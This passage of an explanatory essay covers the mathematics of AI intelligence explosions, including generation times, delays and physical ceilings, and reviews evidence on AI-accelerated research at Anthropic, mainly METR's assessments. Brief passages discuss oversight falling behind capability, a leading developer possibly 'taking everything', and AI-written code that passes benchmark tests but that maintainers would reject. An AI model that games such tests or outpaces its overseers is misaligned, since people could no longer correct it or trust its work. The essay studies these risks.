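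Money connects the loops because better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make better AI. In the version of the condition that includes money, Cunningham and colleagues add the strengths of the loops together. If the software loop contributes 0.8 and the loops that run through spending contribute 0.3, the total is 1.1, and progress accelerates even though neither would be enough alone. A runaway is therefore still possible if r for software is slightly below 1, but it would have to wait for spending and construction.

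Davidson, Halperin and colleagues simulated a simple economy of this kind, using figures based on recent trends in AI. When AI did all software research and 5 per cent of the research in other sectors, their equations reached a singularity within six years. The result requires AI to do all of the software research, but surprisingly little of the research in other sectors.

### Signs in the wider economy

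In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus asked how an approaching singularity would show up in ordinary economic statistics. He argued that the outcome depends on how easily information can replace other goods and inputs, which is the elasticity of substitution again, this time for the whole economy. If computers can easily replace labour and keep getting cheaper, productivity growth should speed up, capital owners' share of income should rise towards 100 per cent, and computers and software should make up a growing share of all capital.

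Nordhaus devised seven tests of this kind, and most were negative. Some measures were moving toward a singularity, but so slowly that it would be about a century away.

His data predate today's AI systems, but not much has changed at ordinary companies since. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three.

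Nordhaus's results are good evidence that the whole economy is not yet in a runaway, but much weaker evidence about AI research. Trammell and Korinek's review of economic models of advanced AI finds that automating all production would raise economic growth dramatically, whereas automating all research might not do so by itself. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve AI software from the broad ones that raise economic output, and only the narrow ones have to feed back for the software loop to accelerate. AI research could therefore accelerate inside a few companies for some time before any of Nordhaus's measures changed.

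## Why accelerating growth need not reach a singularity

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, growth that is faster than exponential always ends in a singularity. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, argued in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026) that this result comes from the choice of equation, and that a real feedback loop would probably behave differently. He first examines the shape of the equation, then the time each pass round the loop takes.

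### Faster than exponential but always finite

Replace kA^p with any function f(A) that stays positive, so that dA/dt = f(A). Since f(A) is the speed at which A grows, a small further gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times all the way from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞

If the total time is finite, A passes every finite level before time t*, so there is a singularity at t*. If the total time is infinite, A still passes every level eventually, but there is no date by which it has passed them all. Growth can be faster than exponential even when the total time is infinite, because faster-than-exponential growth only requires the proportional growth rate, f(A)/A, to rise past every bound as A grows.

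Ord gives the example f(A) = A log A, where log is the natural logarithm. The proportional growth rate is then log A, which rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. Starting from A = 2, the first doubling takes 0.69 units of time, the second 0.41, the third 0.29 and the fourth 0.22. For large n, the nth doubling takes about 1/n. The doubling times shrink towards zero, but too slowly for their sum to be finite. In the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …, the terms ⅓ and ¼ add up to more than ½, as do the next four terms, the next eight, and so on, so the total grows without limit. A is therefore finite at every date, although it grows doubly exponentially, meaning that its logarithm grows exponentially.

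Growth without a singularity isn't necessarily slower than growth with one. The table compares A log A with a hyperbola whose exponent is 1.1. Both curves start at A = 10 with the same initial speed.

| Level of A | Time to reach it if dA/dt = A log A | Time to reach it if dA/dt = 1.83A^1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| 1 million | 1.79 | 2.97 |
| 1 trillion | 2.48 | 4.00 |
| 10⁷⁷ | 4.34 | 4.34 |
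| 10¹⁰⁰ | 4.61 | 4.34 |
| Past every finite level | never | 4.34 |

The curve without a singularity stays ahead of the hyperbola until A reaches about 10⁷⁷, which is far beyond any estimate of how much AI could improve.

Moravec had already found this narrow band of equations between the exponential and the hyperbola. Ord later discovered that Kurzweil, in a 2003 exchange with Moravec and Vinge, had preferred A log A because it avoids infinite knowledge in a finite world. This equation could plausibly arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each learns a little from the others, so that each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number. But if ideas also get harder to find, or the researchers duplicate one another's work, the equation easily falls outside the band. Ord says he would have treated the possibility as an interesting footnote if his second argument had not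 made it much wider.

### How long each pass takes

A differential equation assumes that every tiny gain starts to help at once. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a new AI system before that system can do any research. Feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker also involves a delay. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to return to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps. Those steps are short enough to ignore, but in AI research they may last months.

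Suppose that every pass takes exactly a year and squares the system's ability, on a scale where it starts at 2. Ability goes to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, and after ten years it is a number with 309 digits. The tenth pass alone doubles ability 512 times, or once every 17 hours on average. But ability is still finite, because only ten passes have taken place and each turned one finite number into another. The same is true on every later date. It would also be true if the passes got shorter but never fell below some minimum length, even one second.

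This is why Ord insists on measuring the generation time (how long one pass through the feedback loop takes) as well as the doubling time. In the squaring example, the doubling time shrinks towards zero while the generation time stays constant. A shrinking doubling time is a sign of faster-than-exponential growth, but it does not show that a singularity is coming.

Ord then proves a theorem for loops that work in passes. A has a singularity if, and only if, both of these conditions are true:

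1. The generation times add up to a finite total.
2. The gains in A add up without limit.

He calls the first the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who described a runner covering infinitely many ever-shorter stretches.

If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many passes can finish by any given date, and since each adds a finite amount, A is finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, A can never exceed its starting level plus that total. So a singularity requires that the generation times have a finite total and the gains do not. These conditions are also sufficient. When both hold, all the passes finish by a fixed date, and for any finite level, some pass takes A above it before that date.

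Far exceeding one condition for a singularity does not make up for narrowly failing the other. In one of Ord's examples, the nth pass takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A reaches 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after the fourth pass it has 620 digits. There is still no singularity, because the times 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … have no finite total. In his other example, the nth pass takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds only 1/n to A. These slightly shorter times add up to about 101 units, and the gains have no limit, so there is a singularity. But A takes 12,367 passes to increase by 10. The mathematical singularity occurs because infinitely many passes fit into a finite time, even though each pass adds less than the one before.

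For a case closer to AI development, suppose that ability doubles on each pass, the first pass takes 12 months, and each later pass takes half as long as the one before. The passes take 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months in total, so there is a singularity at 24 months. Yudkowsky's example of researchers who speed up their own computers gives the same kind of series. Now suppose there is also a floor, a minimum time that every pass must take.

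| Months since the start | Ability with no floor | Ability with a 1-month floor | Ability with a 3-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 18 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 21 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 24 | no finite value | 32 | 16 |
| 30 | – | 2,048 | 64 |
| 36 | – | 131,072 | 256 |

The three columns are identical for the first 21 months, so an observer couldn't tell from the record of ability which one the company was in. Without a floor, designing, training and testing a new AI system on the twentieth pass would have to take about a minute. With a floor of three months, ability after three years is 256 times the starting level, which is very large but finite, and it keeps doubling every three months.

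Li and colleagues reach a similar result by adding a delay to the Jones equation. The AI systems doing research today are those finished some months ago, while the difficulty of the next idea depends on today's best software. Over any period as long as the delay, past progress has already fixed the size of the workforce, so growth is finite. The same reasoning applies to the next period, and so on. Any delay, however short, therefore removes the singularity, whatever the returns to research. With their illustrative values, a three-month delay turns growth that would have become infinite after 16.7 months into doubly exponential growth, in which the logarithm of A doubles about every 6.4 months.

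Li and colleagues also note that their proof does not cover a system with another feedback channel that works instantly. Ord's argument might have a similar gap, since AI research involves many loops at once and the quickest might set the overall pace. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, designing a better way to train a model takes months, and an AI agent can rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions, in seconds. Ord replies that the quick loops cover only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so they would soon run out of improvements if the model itself stayed the same. That seems likely, but it is a judgement about engineering that the theorem doesn't establish.

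Every loop takes some time, even one that only rewrites a scaffold. A floor of one second would rule out a singularity, but it would offer little reassurance. The theorem is more useful as a reason to examine the length of the floor, which makes a 512-fold difference after three years in the worked example.

### Infinities that depend on the measure

Physicists took decades to establish that the infinity at Schwarzschild's horizon came from his coordinates. Some measures of AI ability could produce an infinity in the same way. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure of how long a system works before it makes a mistake. Suppose an AI system fails on 10 per cent of hour-long tasks, and its failure rate then falls by one percentage point a month. After t months it fails on (10 − t) per cent of the tasks, so it works for an average of 100/(10 − t) hours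 per failure. This is 10 times the hyperbola A = 10/(10 − t), and it grows to infinity as t approaches 10 months.

| Month | Tasks completed correctly | Hours of work per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 5 | 95% | 20 |
| 9 | 99% | 100 |
| 9.9 | 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100% | no finite value |

The last column has a singularity in month 10, but the middle column rises in a straight line to 100 per cent. Most real systems never become perfectly reliable, though one that did would simply have stopped making mistakes on tasks of this kind, which is not paradoxical.

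The time horizon, a popular measure of AI progress, is the length of task that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate. It behaves rather like the time between failures. If a system makes mistakes at a constant rate per hour of work, its time horizon goes to infinity as that rate falls to zero. A system with an infinite horizon could then do the kinds of computer work in the test for any length of time without failing. It might still learn slowly from experience or lack originality, and another system might solve harder problems with far less computing power. An infinite horizon also would not shorten the generation time by itself, because it measures how long a system can keep working, not how fast it works.

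Other changes of measure leave a singularity in place. One is to replace A with its logarithm, as chess ratings do with a player's strength. Exponential growth in A then becomes linear, and doubly exponential growth becomes exponential. So progress can look faster than exponential on one reasonable scale but not on another. But if A exceeds every finite value before a certain date, so does its logarithm, and the singularity stays on the same date.

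Growth toward a singularity may look much less impressive when measured on a logarithmic scale. If the hyperbola A = 10/(10 − t) counts time in months, A is about 26 million one second before the singularity, while its base-10 logarithm is only 7.4. The logarithm also grows without limit, but it passes every value above 7.4 in that last second.

The percentage in the table removes the infinity because it converts every failure time, however long, to a number below 100. Ord thinks the same could happen with measures such as computing efficiency. If an AI system's efficiency became infinite, it might solve every problem whose answers a program can check but still do poorly at work that no program can grade. Its score on a broader measure would then level off, and the date of the singularity would be when it finished one class of problems.

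Physicists can test whether an infinity in the description of a black hole is physical or comes from the choice of coordinates by calculating a curvature that is the same in every coordinate system. Nobody has an equivalent quantity for intelligence, so a researcher who finds that one measure of AI becomes infinite on some date has to ask what the system could do on that date. For the feedback loop, this means asking whether the system could produce its successor any faster.

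### What would stop the growth

The minimum generation time limits only how fast ability can rise. Ability may also have an upper limit, and Ord describes several possible reasons for one. The data available for training may leave out things that people know but never write down. Neural networks, the type of program behind today's AI, may at their best be much worse than some other kind of program running on the same computer. The best possible silicon chip may perform far below what physics allows. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game from a hopeless position, and might be unable to predict a chaotic system such as the weather.

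An intelligence explosion would stop at the first of these limits it reached. The resulting AI might fall well short of being perfectly rational or knowing everything, although people who discuss intelligence explosions sometimes assume otherwise. Explosions that started from different kinds of AI might also end at different levels.

A ceiling can greatly lower the final level of growth while barely changing its timing. On the hyperbola A = 10/(10 − t), A reaches 100,000 at time 9.9999, and a ceiling at a million would leave the curve almost exactly the same until then. Even if intelligence must level off somewhere, it could still rise quickly before it does.

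In *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, the physicist and AI researcher Dan Roberts examines the limits on hardware. He calculates that a million H100 servers, each holding eight AI chips, would draw about 10 gigawatts before cooling, as much electricity as New York City uses at its summer peak. If the power that AI uses doubled every three months from that level, it would exceed all the sunlight reaching the Earth in about six years. Better chips use less energy for each calculation, but Roberts cites estimates that silicon transistors can shrink only by about another factor of four before random jostling from heat starts to cause errors.

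The speed of light imposes another limit, because the chips in a large computer have to exchange results. The typical distance between chips in a data centre grows with the square root of its area. Light takes more than three microseconds to cross a kilometre, and a chip can run through thousands of cycles in that time. So a bigger computer can do more calculations, but results take longer to travel between its chips.

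The final limit on a technological singularity comes from the physics of black holes. Roberts calculates that about 10³⁷ AI chips in one place would collapse under their own gravity into a black hole. They would have the mass of roughly a hundred million Suns, much like the ball of water that fits inside its own Schwarzschild radius. Training GPT-4 took only about 10⁴ chips. Roberts uses the calculation only to prove that computing power in one place can't be infinite, and he doubts that the limit matters to anyone who thinks of AI as a technology and not as a god. Anyone trying to build such a computer would run out of material first. As Ord points out, the solar system has only one of the galaxy's some 200 billion stars, and reaching the others would be slow.

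### Four phases of an explosion

Ord combines the floor on generation time and the ceiling on ability into a scenario that he finds quite plausible:

1. Human researchers do the work, and ability grows exponentially at human speed.
2. AI systems take over more of the research and the passes get shorter. The growth rate rises, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. The passes reach their minimum length. If each one still multiplies ability by the same factor, growth is exponential again, but at machine speed.
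4. Ability gets close to its ceiling and the curve flattens.

In the second phase, a hyperbola could fit the data very well. Suppose that ability doubles on each pass, the first pass takes a year, and each later pass is 10 per cent shorter than the one before. This pattern extrapolates to a singularity after ten years. If no pass can take less than three months, ability follows the extrapolation for more than seven and a half years, rising about 16,000-fold, and then settles into steady exponential growth. A forecast based on the hyperbola would be accurate for most of the decade but would wrongly predict a singularity at the end. The population equation of 1960 was also accurate for a time and then failed.

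The length of the third phase depends on both limits. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that better software could produce about 10¹³-fold growth, which is 43 doublings. In the worked example, the company would reach that limit in just under 12 years with a floor of three months, or in about five years with a floor of one month.

All of this assumes that each pass keeps doubling ability, which economists try to test by measuring the returns to research. Ord's phases describe how a strong loop behaves when it reaches a limit on speed. If the returns are too low, growth could slow long before the passes reach their minimum length.

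### How early an observer could tell

No measurement over a limited period can prove that growth is heading for a singularity, because the condition for one depends on what happens all the way to infinity. Slow growth at one level of ability can be offset by faster growth later, or the reverse. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. If the pattern continues, growth is finite in every month, reaching 1,000 per cent in the hundredth. Someone who knew only the equation dA/dt = kA^p would mistake this for hyperbolic growth.

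An easier task is to tell whether growth is accelerating at all. Li and colleagues calculate how long this would take in their model, where improvements arrive at random times and there is no delay. They assume ideal conditions for the observer, who sees each improvement as it happens, knows the starting pace, and must choose between only two possibilities: the pace is constant, or it rises by a known percentage with each improvement. The table shows when the observer can make this choice with no more than a 5 per cent chance of error in either direction.

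| Size of each improvement | Improvements the observer must see | Average time this takes | Average time left before the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

If progress comes in many small steps, the observer has enough data to notice the acceleration when the pace has risen by about two-thirds. If each step doubles ability, a short gap between two improvements could easily be luck, so the observer isn't confident until improvements are arriving about 11 times as fast as at the start.

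A real observer wouldn't know the starting pace, so would probably need about 1.6 times as many improvements, though Li and colleagues have not proved this figure. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily slight, no fixed number of improvements would be enough. Outsiders also see product launches and published papers, not individual improvements. Choosing a different starting pace would change the months in the table, but not the contrast between small and large steps.

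In their model, the uncertainty about the singularity's date shrinks only in proportion to the time left. For improvements that double ability, the expected time left is always about 4.2 times the current doubling time. A government that needed 12 months to prepare, and wanted a 95 per cent chance of finishing in time, would have to start while the doubling time was at least 5.6 months. The model starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so on these numbers it would already be too late to have that chance.

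Nobody knows whether the returns to research, r, are above the threshold of 1, and if they are only just above it, the wait could be very long. Li and colleagues fit a probability distribution to a published range for r of about 0.7 to 2.1, which gives a 74 per cent chance that r is above 1. In those cases, the median time to the singularity is 17 months, but there is a 15 per cent chance that it takes more than five years and a 7 per cent chance of more than ten. The average time is infinite, even though the singularity is certain in all of these cases, because it is so far away when r is very close to 1.

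Ord accepts that these difficulties apply to his own work, because he classifies growth by what would happen at infinity, while real growth will depart from the equations at some finite level. He hopes the categories are still useful, as they are in computer science, where people classify programs by how they would handle unlimited inputs although every real input is finite. This is reasonable for the effect of generation time, which appears as soon as the passes reach their minimum duration. It is less convincing for the distinction between A log A and a hyperbola, which did not affect the final ranking in the earlier table until 10⁷⁷.

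### A tenfold speed-up

Suppose that AI makes research ten times faster and that nothing else changes. If human researchers alone would have brought ability to A(t) after t years, AI brings it to A(10t). The curve keeps its shape, so exponential growth stays exponential, but every year brings a decade of progress. Ord warns that this could be dangerous even without a singularity.

A steady tenfold speed-up in AI progress would matter even without a singularity, partly because other things would not speed up by the same factor. Companies would have less time to deliberate, and safety researchers and governments less time to respond. Each new system might also be a much larger advance on the last, so society would have fewer chances to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful AI before very powerful AI arrived. The gaps between companies would widen too. A rival three months behind the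 leader would lack what used to be two and a half years of progress, which could let the leader take everything. GovAI defines an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress compressed into months or less. A tenfold speed-up would count, since two years of progress would take less than two and a half months.

Preventing a singularity would not necessarily ensure safety. Li and colleagues consider a company that moves some of its AI researchers from improving AI to overseeing it. With the parameter values they use, permanently moving half of them delays the singularity from about 17 months to 44 but does not prevent it. Moving a growing share, 47 per cent once ability has risen tenfold and 85 per cent once it has risen a thousandfold, is enough to make growth exponential instead of hyperbolic, which prevents the singularity. In another example they construct, the company eventually moves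 nearly all its AI researchers to oversight and ability grows only exponentially, but oversight still falls further behind because its problems get harder too quickly.

In July 2026, Ord thought that AI research by AI probably wouldn't set off an intelligence explosion, with "probably" being the key word, according to the summary of his interview with Wiblin (2026). He suggests that governments might require the leading AI companies to report their generation times, both for initial training on large amounts of data and for the later training in which a program checks the model's answers. Companies could measure these times today, and a steady fall would give regulators some warning that the second phase had begun.

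## What measurements inside AI companies show

Ord's proposed warning sign is the length of each pass round the loop, but most of the evidence so far concerns its other parts. Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) divides the loop into three links. A more capable AI system supplies more research labour. More labour increases total research effort, which also depends on computing power. More effort produces a more capable system. Evidence for one link isn't evidence for the next, because programmers who work faster may just spend longer waiting for experiments.

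### Programmers with and without AI

The first careful test of whether AI makes labour more productive found that it slowed people down. Between February and June 2025, METR had experienced programmers list tasks on open-source projects they already worked on, then decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent (METR 2026). The programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster.

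The slowdown finding is now out of date, because the tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's. But the programmers' misjudgement still matters, because much of the later evidence consists of people's own estimates.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. For the newcomers, tasks took 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on how long tasks took in either group.

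METR doesn't trust these results and thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. Many programmers refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those who did join held back some tasks that they didn't want to do by hand, and one finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once and couldn't say how long any single task had taken. The trial became harder to run because people found the tools more useful, so this kind of experiment may be least reliable when the speed-up is largest.

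METR therefore also surveyed technical workers, who estimated how AI had changed their work. They reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in value (METR 2026). The two can differ because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. The respondents estimated a 1.3-fold gain in value for March 2025, which falls within the first trial, when AI was slowing programmers down. The survey and the trial covered different people, but the comparison is a reason to discount the 2-fold gain that respondents reported for March 2026.

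### Time horizons

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, usually quoted as the length of task that an AI system has a 50 per cent chance of completing. Researchers measure a task's length by timing skilled people doing it. They then give the same tasks, mostly in software, to the AI system and fit a curve showing how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the researchers who devised the method, cites a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

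That is how long the tasks take a person, and the AI system may need much more or less time. Requiring greater reliability shortens the horizon considerably. For example, if the odds of success halve whenever task length doubles, the same system would have an 80 per cent horizon of only about 1 hour and 12 minutes.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | about 4 minutes |
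| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | early 2025 | about 1½ hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | early 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

METR used to estimate that horizons doubled every seven months. In 2026 it added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and the recent trend became much steeper. *METR Time Horizons* puts it at about tenfold a year, or one doubling every three and a half months, but predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. By its account, companies have been quickly moving computing power into reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, and can't keep doing so at the same rate once that training takes up a sizeable fraction of their spending.

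A few examples can't establish an acceleration. Anthropic illustrates the faster trend with Opus 3, Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.6, but the horizon rose about 22-fold between the first two and only eightfold between the last two. Based on these three models alone, progress would appear to have slowed.

METR is also running out of tasks. It described Mythos Preview's 16-hour result as close to the most it could measure without new ones. In the title of their November paper, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote that models are quickly gaining the skills that AI research needs, and that measuring those skills is becoming more difficult.

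A time horizon measures the feedback loop's output, so a rising trend doesn't show that AI caused the rise. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of ability and found strong evidence of it in three, including time horizons. The cause appears to be reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. They came from an advance in training methods that could have happened even if AI had contributed nothing to the research.

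### Anthropic's account of its own work

Evidence about causes has to come from inside the companies. In June 2026 Anthropic published some in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. By May, its model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged into its main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. (One sentence compares 2026 with 2021–2025 instead, but output per engineer had already begun to climb in 2025.)

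Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. Engineers also now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it, so review has become a bottleneck.

In March, Anthropic also asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026), an outside group, had already reviewed an earlier survey in the company's February risk report. It found the survey weak evidence because of the small sample, the coarse questions and Anthropic's framing of them. In that survey, Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

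It is also unclear what "four times" means. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt offers a strict interpretation, in which the company would be equally happy if its staff lost all AI help but worked four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking. He considers a gain that large very unlikely.

Anthropic tests every new Claude model by giving it a program that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the program run as fast as possible without changing the results. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

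The 52-fold speedup depends on how much the starting program could be improved, so it doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster. The comparison between models is more informative, since they all started from the same program. It shows a very large gain at one kind of research task, where someone else has set the goal and the measure of success is speed.

Two other tests came closer to research judgement. In one, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. Two people closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined working time, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did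 not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

In the other, Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an investigation in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how things had turned out, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time for Mythos Preview and 51 per cent for Opus 4.5. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. The AI is therefore often useful when a researcher has chosen badly, but it would usually have made good decisions worse.

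### What eight times as much code implies

Research output grows more slowly than the amount of code researchers write. In a METR note that some colleagues disagree with, Kwa (2026) tried to estimate how much more research gets done when researchers write eight times as much code. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code, and AI doesn't help with the other half. In the simplest economic model, research output is then proportional to the square root of the amount of code, so eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research.

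Kwa found that the estimate hardly depends on how well code can replace the rest of a researcher's work, staying between about 2.75 and 2.91. If code is a poor substitute, people who can write it faster shift much of their time to other work, so total code can rise eightfold only if each hour of coding has become perhaps 23 times as productive. If code is a good substitute, people spend more of their day on it, and a fivefold gain per hour is enough. The eightfold rise rules out the extreme case in which the two kinds of work are useful only in fixed proportions, because total code could then never have more than doubled.

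The bigger uncertainty is whether each line of code is still as useful as before. By the central estimate from METR's first trial, programmers wrote 1.83 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Correcting for that reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold. If AI also helps more with unimportant code than with important code, researchers are only about twice as productive. Staff may also write things that are barely useful because it has become easy and fun. After allowing for all this, Kwa's central guess is that researchers are about 2.5 times as productive.

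Research speeds up by less than researchers' productivity does, because it also needs computing power. Kwa cites a rule suggested by Greenblatt, in which research speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this rule, making researchers 2.83 times as productive with the same chips would speed up research by a factor of 1.77, and doubling its speed would require making them about 3.5 times as productive. This helps explain how Anthropic could report in April that AI was still "well short" of doubling its overall pace while its staff felt several times more productive.

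### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how Anthropic let METR examine the whole feedback loop from 12 August to 29 October. METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR, a non-profit funded by donations, took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models.

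In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 times or near 3 times.

The public evidence relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR fitted one line to the scores before October 2025 and another to the scores since, then compared their slopes and found that the second was steeper.

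| Which scores METR or Anthropic used | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, before adding the newest internal ones | about 1.7 times |
| Anthropic's models, including the newest internal ones (main estimate) | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same question under other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

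The first figure is an earlier estimate from one of Anthropic's system cards, the reports that accompany its models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the case for acceleration depends on the internal models, because from public models alone one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old speed.

At 1.9 times the old pace, one year brings nearly as much progress as two years did before. The confidence interval doesn't include 1, so chance variation in the scores is unlikely to explain the whole difference. But the interval accounts only for scatter around the chosen lines, and a different method can reduce the acceleration to almost nothing.

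METR suggests two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's index may have underrated its earlier models, in which case the company was already improving quickly and has accelerated less than it seems. Or Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, which would make the comparison misleading. Which explanation is right determines whether the acceleration was 40 or 90 per cent.

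METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but said this was substantially uncertain. It thought other causes had probably contributed in late 2025. Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. If 80 per cent is right, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times what it was, or about 1.3 times if the figure for all developers is the better guide.

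The public can't check that 80 per cent. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was free to give its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a list of which important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR had seen the hidden evidence, and wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to rely on trust much more for METR's judgement about causes than for its estimate of the pace.

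Anthropic's safety policy treats a twofold acceleration of research, plausibly caused by AI, as a threshold. In an August report, the company told the public that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of that report gave a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

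### Other explanations for the doubling

Even if progress at Anthropic doubled in speed, AI may not have been the cause. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, points out that the scores of OpenAI's models also began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. Nobody credited AI agents then, because agents were not yet good enough. The usual explanation was large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic's change was about the same size and came about a year later, so perhaps it also came from reinforcement learning.

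Industry-wide figures can hide differences between companies. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026, which looks faster than exponential. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic's share of the total was rising. The sum of two steady exponentials with different growth rates always speeds up towards the faster rate, even without any feedback between them.

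The nostalgebraist explanation fits METR's view that causes other than AI were at work in late 2025. It fits the later months less well, since METR thinks AI became the main cause then, but METR's reasons are redacted. Model size is another possible cause. The programmer dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump with the first Mythos model, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace, matches the points quite well. METR had argued against a jump alone, but a jump combined with a moderate acceleration is harder to rule out with so few models.

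Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts the acceleration but attributes less of it to AI. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong reason to buy them more computing power for experiments, because their ideas need testing. Allowing for this, he estimates that AI's share falls below 50 per cent. Under Greenblatt's rule, labour accounts for 55 per cent of the gain if labour and compute grow in proportion, and 55 per cent of METR's 80 per cent would be 44 per cent. METR's confidence about *training* compute doesn't settle this, because experiments are a separate use of chips.

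If the company bought the extra chips only because of AI, AI can reasonably be credited with the resulting gains when the question is whether the whole business is speeding up. But those gains don't count toward the software loop, which is supposed to run on the chips a company already has.

### Work without a clear score

METR's estimate is for well-specified tasks, and results differ when nobody can define success in advance. In a March study listed in METR's *Notes*, its researchers found that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a popular benchmark's tests.

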